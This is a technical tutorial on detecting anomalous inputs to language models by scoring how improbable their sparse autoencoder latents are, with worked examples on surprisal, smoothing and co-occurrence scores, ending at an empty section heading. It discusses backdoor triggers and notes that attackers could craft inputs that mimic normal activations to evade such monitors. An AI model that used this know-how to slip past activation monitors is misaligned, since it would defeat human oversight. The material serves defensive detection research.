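# Detecting anomalous inputs by how improbable their sparse autoencoder latents are

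## What a sparse code is and what it means to score one

Anomaly detection means identifying inputs that differ from a body of data assumed to be normal. A detector for a neural network can examine the input, the output, or the internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes in between. Activations are useful because two inputs that look alike and lead to the same output can still produce different activations. But activations are hard to interpret, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) attributes to neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Neurons probably do this because a language model represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many of them.

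A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units. The units are called latents, and the full set, usually many thousands, is called the dictionary. Each latent has its own direction in activation space and is zero on most inputs. By recording which latents fire on normal data, one can then work out how improbable a new input's latents are.

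### From activation to code

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one activation vector per token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, write the two halves of an SAE in what is now the standard form (the symbols here differ slightly):

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

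Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives $M$ raw values, or pre-activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of them to zero. What remains is the code $z$, one entry per latent. The decoder runs the other way. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_j$ of latent $j$, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions:

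$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \in S(x)} z_j\, d_j, \qquad S(x) = \{\, j : z_j > 0 \,\}.$$

The active set $S(x)$ contains the latents that fire, however strongly. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses the same definition to compare benchmarks by the latents their questions activate. Training adjusts all the weights so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$ while the active set stays small.

Autoencoders differ mainly in $\sigma$. The oldest rule is ReLU, which keeps positive values and zeroes negative ones. ReLU does not produce a sparse code by itself, so training adds a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty also shrinks every positive activation towards zero, which matters when activation strengths are used as evidence. Their rule, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest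 values and zeroes the rest, with no penalty. A kept value could be negative, but that almost never happens at sensible settings of $k$, so exactly $k$ latents are active on every token.

JumpReLU, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_j$. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. Suppose four latents have pre-activations 2.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5. ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the first two, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.0 keeps only the first. If the next token gives 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and −0.5, JumpReLU keeps three and TopK still keeps two. The method in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixes the average number of active latents over a batch but lets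 the number vary between tokens.

The choice of activation function determines whether a detector can learn anything from the number of active latents. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of how transformers generalise, argues that an atypical input tends to activate more latents than usual, often ones that rarely fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU code can show that increase, but a top-k code always has $k$ active latents, so anything unusual about a token can show only in which latents are active or how strongly they fire.

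### The detection problem

The detector starts from trusted data, which are inputs on which there is good reason to think the network behaves normally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a defender who receives a trained network and a trusted set, but does not know how the network was trained or what kind of anomaly to expect. The detector gives each untrusted input a single score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. This setup covers several older problems, including the detection of adversarial inputs, which are crafted to fool the network, and of inputs from outside the training distribution. It also covers backdoors, where an attacker has trained the network to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input.

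The task is hard because there are no anomaly labels. Erik Jenner and collaborators note in their research agenda, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, that the detector may have untrusted inputs to learn from, but nobody has marked which of them are anomalous. With those labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) distinguish between online and offline detectors. Online detectors learn only from trusted data and have to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. Offline detectors also learn from the unlabelled test data, which suits settings where a few early misses are tolerable.

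Two figures summarise how well a set of scores separates anomalous inputs from normal ones. Both need labels, which the evaluator has and the detector does not. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For FPR95, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, then measures the share of anomalous inputs that get accepted along with them. Lower is better, and a random score gives 0.95. (The name makes sense once "normal" is the positive class: an accepted anomaly is then a false positive.)

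A detector can have a high AUROC and the worst possible FPR95. Suppose every anomaly scores higher than 90% of normal inputs and lower than the other 10%. The AUROC is 0.90, but the FPR95 is 1, because the threshold that flags the highest-scoring 5% of normal inputs misses every anomaly. That threshold also produces 50,000 false alarms per million normal inputs.

### Unusual codes and unusual reasons

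Much of the interest in these detectors comes from mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag outputs that a network produces for unusual reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, illustrates this with a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted data, a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the predicted picture may be identical, but the reason for it has changed, and the detector should flag it. The detector therefore looks for outliers in how the network handles an input, which may occur even when the input looks ordinary and may be absent when the input is very odd.

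An improbable code is only a proxy for an unusual mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that dictionary methods identify active latents, whereas mechanisms are in the network's parameters. A question about an obscure medieval treaty may activate latents that were never active on the trusted data, even though the model answers it as it answers any other question. An unusual mechanism may also run on familiar latents. Keenan and colleagues stress that an attacker could cause this second failure deliberately, by crafting inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while imitating normal activation patterns. They therefore avoid activations and instead measure how far the trusted samples can account for the model's output when its parameters shift slightly. An SAE computes its code only from the activation, so the code has the same weakness. There is also no generally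 accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism" to check a detector against, as Jenner acknowledges, so the field relies on test cases such as backdoors, where the experimenter planted the mechanism and knows when it is active.

### The case for sparse codes, and the missing latent

Jenner and his collaborators proposed applying simple anomaly detectors in the sparse basis and measuring how much their performance on a benchmark improves, but reported no results. They meant this partly as a test of autoencoders, since it is hard to judge an autoencoder by how interpretable it seems, while a detection score is a plain number. The sparse basis might help because, if latents track separate concepts, an odd input may change a few entries of the code from zero to nonzero, whereas in the raw activation it would cause a slight shift across thousands of coordinates. An analyst could also look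 up the latent that triggered the alarm and see what usually activates it.

The main objection is that an autoencoder learns its dictionary from data, so the dictionary may have no latent for an anomaly that never occurred in that data. The encoder will then either describe the anomalous part of the activation with latents that normally mean something else or leave it out. If it is left out, the anomaly remains only in the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, which no score of the code can measure. *At the Edge of Understanding* scores the error too, with an "energy score" that combines reconstruction error with the activity of rare latents. But every autoencoder leaves a reconstruction error, so this part of the signal is not a reason to choose a sparse one, and a dense autoencoder might be easier to train.

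A better solution is to train the dictionary on the untrusted data as well, and to use the trusted data only to determine which latents are normal. The dictionary may then learn a latent for the anomaly, which would stand out because it doesn't activate on trusted data. However, the dictionary can only learn such a latent if anomalies are common enough in the untrusted data, so this method can't catch the first one. An anomaly might still show up indirectly in an older dictionary, if it changes the correlations between latents.

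The strength of the objection probably depends on the anomaly. McDougall and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, and a dictionary that broad should have latents for familiar concepts that appear in an unfamiliar setting. Behaviour that the model learns afterwards is a harder case. Johnston and colleagues faced this case when they used autoencoders from the base models to look for quirks that fine-tuning had added.

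### A running example

Concrete numbers make the scores easier to compare. Take a top-k autoencoder with $M = 16{,}384$ latents, of which exactly $k = 64$ fire on each token, and a trusted set of $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ tokens. The trusted data then contain 64 million firings, or about 3,906 per latent. A latent's firing rate is the share of trusted tokens on which it is active, and the mean rate here is

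$$\bar{p} = \frac{64}{16{,}384} \approx 0.0039.$$

These figures are realistic, if slightly dense. The Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders have between about 16,000 and a million latents. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the page for one part of the release, groups them by the number of active latents, with 10 to 20 called "small", 30 to 60 "medium" and 60 to 150 "large". The example has the narrowest of those widths and is at the bottom of the "large" band. *Qwen-Scope* uses top-k autoencoders with 50 or 100 active latents out of roughly 32,000 to 128,000, so their mean firing rates are between 0.0006 and 0.003.

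The firing rates are skewed, which the mean doesn't show. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% fired on more than a tenth of tokens. Those few take up a good share of the 64 places in the example, because the firing rates must sum to exactly 64 and a latent that fires on nearly every token uses almost one place by itself.

There are about $10^{180}$ ways to choose 64 latents from 16,384, and the trusted data can contain at most a million of them. Most new tokens, including ordinary ones, will therefore have an active set that has never occurred before, so the novelty of the whole set can't be used to detect anomalies. A score has to use smaller pieces that recur often enough to count. It can use which latents fire, which fire together (their co-occurrence), and how strongly they fire. Five invented test tokens, each with 64 active latents,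 show how these kinds of evidence differ.

| Token | Its active latents | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar latents in familiar company, at their usual strengths | Nothing |
| B | 63 familiar latents and one that never fired on the trusted data | One latent |
| C | Familiar latents, including two common ones that never fired on the same trusted token | One pair |
| D | The usual latents, one of them at three times its usual strength | One strength |
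| E | Familiar latents, but without one that fires on nearly every trusted token | One absence |

The new latent in B may be harmless, so B is harder to judge than it looks. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead only after it has not fired for ten million tokens, so one that does not fire in a million trusted tokens may just respond to something rare. A score that treats latents one at a time cannot detect C, because each latent in the pair is common. D has the active set of an ordinary token, so only a score that uses the activation values can distinguish it from A.

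E is hard to score for a different reason. A score that adds up a term for each active latent has no term for a missing one, and top-k selection fills the missing latent's place with another, which may be quite ordinary. Yet the absence can be informative. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens and found that many have identifiable functions, such as tracking the position in a sentence or regulating how spread out the model's predictions are. They also found that the densest latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so when one doesn't fire, the first thing to check is whether its partner fired instead.

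## Scoring the rarity of single latents

The simplest scores treat each latent separately. They use one statistic per latent, the count $c_j$ of trusted tokens on which latent $j$ was active. The estimated firing rate is $\hat p_j = c_j/N$. In the running example, the detector stores 16,384 counts and looks up 64 of them to score a new token.

### From a count to a likelihood

The crudest score is the number of active latents that never fired on the trusted data:

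$$U(x) = \bigl|\{\, j \in S(x) : c_j = 0 \,\}\bigr|.$$

Token A scores 0 and token B scores 1. EleutherAI, a research group that has tried this score on a language model, calls it $l_0$, which is confusing because L0 usually means the total number of active latents. The count is easy to explain to an analyst, but a latent that fired once in a million trusted tokens adds nothing to it, just like one that fired on half of them.

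Surprisal gives a graded version. The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, in nats if the logarithm is natural, so rarer latents contribute more:

$$R(x) = \sum_{j \in S(x)} -\ln \hat p_j.$$

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the firing rates, so this score treats the active latents as independent events. It also has no term for latents that stay silent. The full independent Bernoulli model, in which every latent is a separate biased coin, includes them:

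$$L(x) = -\sum_{j \in S(x)} \ln \hat p_j \;-\! \sum_{j \notin S(x)} \ln(1-\hat p_j) \;=\; C + \sum_{j \in S(x)} \ln\frac{1-\hat p_j}{\hat p_j}.$$

The constant $C = -\sum_j \ln(1-\hat p_j)$ is a sum over the whole dictionary, but it is the same for every token, so the detector can omit it and add up only the log odds of the active latents. This takes no more computation than $R$.

Take a token with five active latents, whose firing rates are 0.2, 0.05, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

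| Firing rate | Trusted tokens with the latent active | Surprisal if active | Surprisal if silent | Log odds against firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200,000 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 1.386 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 2.996 | 0.051 | 2.944 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 4.605 | 0.010 | 4.595 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.001 | 6.907 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 9.210 | 0.000 | 9.210 |
| Total | | 25.33 | 0.29 | 25.04 |

The unseen-latent count is 0, since all five latents have fired before. The summed surprisal is 25.33 nats, which corresponds to a probability of $10^{-11}$, and the two rarest latents contribute 16.1 of those nats. Summing log odds instead gives 25.04, and almost all of this small difference comes from the latent that fires on a fifth of tokens.

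The silent terms matter only for latents that fire very often. Suppose a latent with a firing rate of 0.99 is silent on token E. Its silence has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, whereas firing would have had a surprisal of 0.01 nats, so $L$ rises by about 4.6 nats and $R$ barely changes. A silent latent with the mean firing rate of 0.0039 adds only 0.0039 nats. Such terms add up to about 64 nats over the whole dictionary, but the total is nearly the same on every token, so it doesn't help tell tokens apart.

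### Latents with a count of zero

Both sums are infinite for token B, because the estimated rate of its new latent is zero and its surprisal is therefore infinite. That one latent outweighs all other evidence. But a count of zero is only weak evidence about the true rate. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it fires on none of $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$, which falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$. So if a latent never fires in a million tokens, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 in a million.

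That bound is too tight for many latents, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) note in *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 autoencoders for the model Llama 3.1 8B, that activations from the same document tend to be highly correlated. They cut each document off at 1,024 tokens, so a million trusted tokens cut off that way would come from about 1,000 documents. For a latent that responds to a topic, documents are the better unit to count. If the latent fired in none of them, the bound is about 3 documents in 1,000, and a normal topic could easily be that rare.

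Some latents have a count of zero because they never fire on anything. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k autoencoders with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. For every language model they could find a configuration with no dead latents. For many of the protein and vision models, even the best configuration left most latents dead. They explain this by splitting a latent's pre-activation at the start of training, when the biases are zero, into two parts:

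$$w_j \cdot x = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's encoder direction and $\mu$ is the mean activation. The first part is the same for every input. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, latents pointing away from the mean are always negative and never fire, and those pointing strongly towards it fire on everything. Training can correct this only slowly. Subtracting the mean beforehand cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

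A latent that died this way would fire only if an input moved the activation far from the mean. That would be a strong sign of an anomaly, though simply measuring the distance from the mean would probably detect it too. The same paper describes another way a latent in a top-k autoencoder can have a zero count: its pre-activations may be positive but never rank among the $k$ largest. Such a latent could fire for the first time on an input where other latents happen to have low pre-activations, which is much less alarming.

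The usual remedy for infinite surprisal is additive smoothing. The detector adds a small number $\alpha$ to the count of tokens with the latent active, and again to the count of tokens with it silent:

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{c_j + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}.$$

This also protects $L$ from a latent that fired on every trusted token, whose silence would otherwise have infinite surprisal. Smoothing has almost no effect on latents with thousands of firings. For the rarest ones, the choice of $\alpha$ matters a good deal:

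| $\alpha$ | Surprisal, never seen | Surprisal, seen once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 18.4 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

An unseen latent's surprisal is only slightly higher than that of a latent seen once when $\alpha = 1$, but much higher when $\alpha = 0.01$. With either value, a single unseen latent can be hard to detect in the sum. Suppose the surprisals of the active latents on ordinary tokens average 4 nats with a standard deviation of 2, and vary roughly independently. The sum over 64 of them then has a standard deviation of 16 nats. Replacing a typical latent with an unseen one, at $\alpha = 0.5$, adds 10.5 nats, which is less than one standard deviation of the sum. The summed score therefore probably misses token B, although the crude count detects it.

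### Ordinary text contains unseen latents

How often should a normal token activate a latent that the trusted data never did? The Good-Turing estimate answers this without any assumption about the distribution of firing rates. Statisticians first used it for species: from a sample of animals, estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet seen. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, extend it to observations that can show several features at once, as a token does with its latents. Let $K_1$ be the number of latents that fired on exactly one trusted token. Then

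$$\text{expected unseen latents on the next token} \;\approx\; \frac{K_1}{N}.$$

A latent with rate $p_j$ first fires on token $N+1$ with probability $p_j(1-p_j)^N$. It fires exactly once in $N+1$ tokens with probability $(N+1)\,p_j(1-p_j)^N$, since the single firing could come at any of $N+1$ places. Summing both over latents shows that the expected number of new latents on token $N+1$ is the expected number seen exactly once in $N+1$ tokens, divided by $N+1$. For large $N$, using $N$ tokens instead of $N+1$ makes no practical difference.

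Ayed and colleagues also give a more intuitive interpretation of $K_1/N$, which treats each trusted token in turn as the new one. If we remove a token from the data, the latents that only it activated disappear too, and $K_1/N$ is the average number that disappear, taken over all trusted tokens.

Suppose that 200 latents in the running example fired exactly once. A new token then activates 0.0002 unseen latents on average, which sounds negligible. But texts have many tokens. If the firings are independent, the probability of at least one in a text of $T$ tokens is $1 - e^{-0.0002\,T}$:

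| Length of ordinary text | Expected unseen latents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10,000 tokens | 2 | 86% |

A rule that flags any text with an unseen latent would therefore flag most long documents, even if nothing is wrong with them. The later section on decisions about whole inputs covers how to correct for length.

The estimate also suggests a value for $\alpha$. If 800 latents never fired and 200 fired once, the unseen latents are expected to fire 0.0002 times per token in total, or $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ times each. Smoothing gives the same rate when $\alpha = K_1/K_0 = 0.25$, where $K_0$ is the number of unseen latents, and the surprisal is then 15.2 nats. Some of the 800 may be dead, in which case the others fire more often.

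The estimate's usual error is much smaller than the worst-case bound that Ayed and colleagues prove. With 64 active latents per token and a million tokens, their bound on the root-mean-square error is about 0.011, some fifty times the estimate, so it is of little use here. If 100 latents fired exactly twice, the standard error is about 0.00002, or a tenth of the estimate.

Dependence between tokens is a bigger worry, because the derivation assumes that tokens are independent, though its expected value does not require the latents to be independent of one another. A topic latent that fires five times in one trusted document and nowhere else isn't counted among the latents seen once, so $K_1/N$ underestimates how often new documents bring new latents. It is safer to divide the number of latents that occurred in exactly one trusted document by the number of trusted documents. This gives the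 expected number of new latents in the next document of similar length.

### The effect of the activation rule

A summed score increases with every additional active latent that fires on less than half of tokens, even one that isn't rare. Sixteen latents with a firing rate of 0.2 have a total surprisal of 25.8 nats, slightly more than the five latents in the worked example, two of which were rare. When the number of active latents varies, as with ReLU and JumpReLU, $R$ therefore partly measures how many fire. Using $L$ doesn't solve this, because the log odds are also positive for any latent with a rate below one half.

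The number of active latents can rise even in ordinary text. He et al. trained their autoencoders with a top-k rule, then replaced it with a threshold chosen so that an average of 50 latents fire per training token. When they ran the autoencoders on documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, the average rose to 55 towards the end. At 4 nats each, the five additional latents would add 20 nats to a token's summed surprisal, more than twice as much as a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens. A detector calibrated on short texts would therefore flag the later parts of long ones.

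One can divide the sum by the number of active latents, or compare each token only with trusted tokens that have a similar number. Both corrections discard the count, which may itself help detect anomalies if, as *At the Edge of Understanding* argues, atypical inputs activate more latents. It seems better to keep the count as a separate score, so that an analyst can tell whether the number of latents or their rarity caused an alarm.

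With exactly $k$ active latents, the sum can't rise in this way, but the model's assumption that latents fire independently must be false. If all 16,384 latents fired independently at the mean rate, the number active would vary from token to token with a standard deviation of about 8. It would be exactly 64 only 5% of the time, so the model assigns 95% of its probability to codes that the autoencoder cannot produce. With unequal rates, this proportion is somewhat lower. This error doesn't change how tokens are ranked, because conditioning the model on 64 active latents shifts every score by the same constant.

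A bigger problem is that latents in a top-k code compete for a fixed number of places. A latent can drop out because others became stronger, even if its own pre-activation did not change, so its firing rate depends on what else was in the trusted data. He et al. give this as a reason for switching to a threshold, where a latent fires whenever its own pre-activation is high enough. The switch probably doesn't make latents much less interpretable. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google's earlier autoencoders for Gemma 2, reports that human raters saw little difference between latents from JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders.

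### How often latents fire in practice

Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than a tenth of tokens. Sun and colleagues studied the dictionaries of 16,384 latents that *Gemma Scope* provides for Gemma 2 2B. At layer 25, the last layer, they found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents at that layer, so the total is about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. That share is ten times the one mentioned earlier for dictionaries of 131,000 latents, but the counts are not far apart, since 0.06% of 131,000 is just under 80. The comparison is loose because the models and layers differ. With firing rates above 0.1, at least ten of the 105 latents are active on an average token, and each adds at most 2.3 nats to the summed surprisal.

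Better training probably wouldn't remove dense latents. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by these latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the result, almost no dense latents formed. The number of dense latents also levelled off early in training. It was stable across the model's middle layers and rose in the last two layers.

The independent model can miss anomalies in the opposite pairs that dense latents form. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the two latents in most pairs never fire together. If each had a firing rate of 0.4, the independent model would predict that both fire on 16% of tokens, giving their joint firing a surprisal of only 1.8 nats. An event that never occurred in the trusted data would therefore be scored as ordinary. The next section covers models of dependence, which are meant to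 catch such events.

Newer dictionaries may have no dense latents. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty on latents that fire too often, and its aggressive form eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. In such a dictionary, a silent latent adds at most 0.105 nats, so the full Bernoulli score nearly equals the summed surprisal plus a constant. Token E's anomaly can't occur in the code, because no latent fires on nearly every token.

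He and colleagues consider it satisfactory if about 10% of latents never fire in 100,000 tokens. That is about 3,300 latents in a dictionary of 32,768. Some are extremely rare and others are failures of training. They also try to keep dense latents below 2% of the dictionary. The 2% limit has no effect at that width, because 500 latents (1.5% of the dictionary) that each fire on a tenth of tokens would already fill all 50 places per token.

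Firing rates also depend on the width of the dictionary. If the number of active latents stays at 50 and the dictionary grows from 32,768 to 131,072 latents, the mean rate falls by a factor of four, which adds 1.4 nats to the surprisal of a latent that fires at the mean rate. Rates are lower in wide dictionaries partly because their latents are more specific. In the wider of two dictionaries, He and colleagues found a latent that fires only on Brexit, while the closest match in the narrower one responded to historical movements in general. A sentence about Brexit might look rare with the wider dictionary and common with the narrower one, although the language model processes it identically. Scores from different dictionaries are therefore not comparable without recalibration.

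A rare concept may have no latent of its own. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite earlier work on a very large dictionary that had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for individual coffee shops or street intersections. That work suggested that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary with a billion latents. If more general latents activate in place of the missing one, the rarest concepts get low surprisal. Muhamed and colleagues improve coverage by fine-tuning an autoencoder on text from a chosen subject, such as physics or toxic language. This helps anomaly detection only if one knows roughly which subject the anomaly will come from.

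### The cluster of ultra-rare latents

The most damaging case for summed surprisal is an early autoencoder that Neel Nanda trained in 2023 to replicate Anthropic's work on a single-layer language model, described in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. It had 16,384 latents, as in the running example, but he trained it with an L1 penalty instead of a top-k rule. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In the Anthropic autoencoder he compared it with, 4% of latents were dead and 7% were in this ultra-rare group. Nanda suspected that his simpler method of restarting failed latents might explain the difference.

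Almost all the rare latents were near-copies of one another. For 97.5% of them, the encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, where 1 means identical directions. An activation far along that average direction therefore makes them fire together, and 95% of them fired on one input.

This badly distorts a score that adds surprisals. Sixty per cent of the dictionary is about 9,830 latents, and 95% of those is about 9,340. Each has a surprisal of at least 9.2 nats, so together they add about 86,000 nats, whereas the running example's tokens average at most 355. Yet all of these latents reflect something close to a single event, a movement of the activation along one direction. If this happens on one token in 10,000, the correct surprisal is 9.2 nats, and the sum has counted it more than nine thousand times. Any token that activates even a tenth of the cluster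 would rank above every other kind of anomaly.

It's also unclear whether the event means anything. Nanda tried to interpret the shared direction and mostly failed. Deleting the whole cluster only reduced reconstruction quality from 92% to 91% on his measure. But the same direction appeared when he trained again from a different random start, so it may reflect something real in the language model. A commenter on the post suggested instead that these latents are gradually dying, and that the last stage takes very long because training can change a latent's encoder only when the latent fires. If so, their firing rates would depend on when training stopped.

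Several repairs are possible, each with a drawback. Leaving out all latents with a firing rate below 1 in 10,000 removes the cluster, but also the rare latents that are most useful to a detector. Using the largest single surprisal instead of the sum prevents copies from inflating the score, but it also ignores the combined evidence from several moderately rare latents. Merging latents with nearly identical encoder directions before counting seems best, and it requires only the autoencoder's weights. Even without these repairs, a top-k rule limits the effect of a cluster, since at most 64 of its members can fire on one token, but at 9.2 nats each they would still contribute 589 nats.

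Newer dictionaries probably have less of this problem. Nanda reported in a later comment that with a two-layer model he got dead latents but fairly few ultra-rare ones. He and colleagues didn't use a method for reviving dead latents, because these were rarely a problem. McDougall and colleagues found that most latents in their dictionaries fire rarely, but that rarer latents tend to be easier to interpret, the opposite of what Nanda saw in his cluster.

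However, a low firing rate alone is no longer strong evidence that a latent belongs to the cluster. Some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have a million latents with only about 10 active per token, so the mean rate is one in 100,000. Nearly all their latents must fall below Nanda's cut-off of one in 10,000, whether or not they are copies of one another. The cluster was distinctive because its members shared a direction and fired together, and none of these newer studies reports testing its rarest latents for this. Anyone who wants to sum surprisals can check by comparing the rare latents' encoder directions and finding the largest number that fire on any one trusted token.

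## Scoring unusual combinations of latents

Two common latents fire on token C, but they never fired together on any trusted token. No single-latent score can detect this, so a detector has to record which latents fire together.

Auditors face a similar problem. Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, distinguish "global" anomalies, which are journal entries with a rare value, from "local" ones, which combine common values in a rare way. Global anomalies are often plain errors. Local ones carry a higher risk of fraud and are much harder to detect, because people who commit fraud try to imitate regular entries. Das and Schneider (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets*, found that scoring records by overall likelihood tends to pick out rare values. They got better results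 by comparing each record with the marginal distributions of subsets of its attributes.

Work on language models often still considers each latent separately. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), for instance, selects suspicious latents by how much each one's average activation differs between clean and suspicious inputs. This method would miss a trigger that changed only which latents fire together.

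### Pointwise mutual information

Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of trusted tokens on which latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, and let $\hat p_{ij} = c_{ij}/N$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares this rate with the one expected if the two latents were independent:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(i,j) = \ln \frac{\hat p_{ij}}{\hat p_i\, \hat p_j}.$$

Two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens should fire together on 100 of a million tokens by chance. If they do so 400 times, their PMI is $\ln 4$, or 1.4 nats. If they do so 10 times, it is −2.3 nats. The pair score adds up the negative PMI of every pair in the active set, so pairs that seldom fire together raise it:

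$$Q(x) = -\sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S(x)}} \mathrm{pmi}(i,j).$$

Because PMI divides by the firing rates, a rare latent doesn't raise this score just by being rare. The score also can't be estimated for token B, because its new latent has no joint firings to count. A detector would therefore need both kinds of score.

Token C's pair has a count of zero, so its PMI is minus infinity. Adding a constant to the count, as for single latents, works badly here. If two latents should have fired together 0.01 times and the detector replaces their count of zero with 0.5, their PMI becomes $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, as if they often fired together. It is better to add the same number $\beta$ to the observed and the expected count:

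$$\widetilde{\mathrm{pmi}}(i,j) = \ln\frac{c_{ij}+\beta}{E_{ij}+\beta}, \qquad E_{ij} = N\,\hat p_i\,\hat p_j.$$

This pulls the PMI towards zero when both counts are small and hardly changes it when they are large.

### When a zero count is evidence

The running example has 134 million possible pairs of latents, and each token contains 2,016 active pairs. A million trusted tokens therefore contain about 2 billion joint firings, or 15 for the average pair. What a count of zero means depends on how often the two latents fire:

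| Firing rate of each latent | Expected joint firings | Chance of none, if independent | Contribution to the pair score ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | 4.6 nats |
| 0.001 | 1 | 37% | 0.7 nats |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 nats |

At a rate of 0.01, the two latents almost certainly exclude each other. At 0.001, they could easily have never fired together by chance, and at 0.0001, a joint firing would have been surprising. The contribution is largest for the opposite pairs of dense latents. At the 40% firing rate used earlier, they would be expected to fire together 160,000 times by chance, so a first joint firing adds 12 nats.

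With so many pairs, some will have a count of zero by chance. If every latent fired independently at the mean rate, about 40 pairs would have a count of zero. To reduce the chance of any such pair to 5%, the expected count has to be about 22, which requires two latents that each fire at a rate of about 0.0047.

Most pairs are probably below this level, because joint counts are even more skewed than firing rates. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a mean count of 179 and a median of 3 for pairs of latents in Pythia-70m, a small language model. Each pair apparently joins a latent at the input of a network block with one at the block's output, so these counts are only a rough guide to pairs within one dictionary.

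The standard error of a PMI is roughly $1/\sqrt{c_{ij}}$ if tokens are independent. That is 0.1 nats for a pair with 100 joint firings, 0.26 for one with 15, and 1 for a pair seen once. But as with single latents, the dependence between tokens of one document can make a zero count uninformative. Suppose the million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and two topic latents each fire on every token of 10 documents and nowhere else. Both have a firing rate of 0.01, so if they were independent, we would expect them to fire together on 100 tokens. But each document they share adds 1,000 joint firings, and the expected number of shared documents is only 0.1. The two latents would have a joint count of zero about 90% of the time even if their topics were unrelated. For such latents, it is better to count shared documents rather than shared tokens.

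The Good-Turing estimate also applies to pairs. If 20 million of the 134 million pairs fired together exactly once, the next normal token should contain about 20 pairs that have never occurred before, so simply counting new pairs would be far less useful than counting new latents. The detector also needs a second set of trusted tokens for setting the threshold. Every pair on a token that supplied the counts has a count of at least one, because the token itself contributed to it. A threshold set on those same tokens would therefore not account for new pairs, and ordinary tokens might trigger the detector constantly.

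### Why adding up pairs goes wrong

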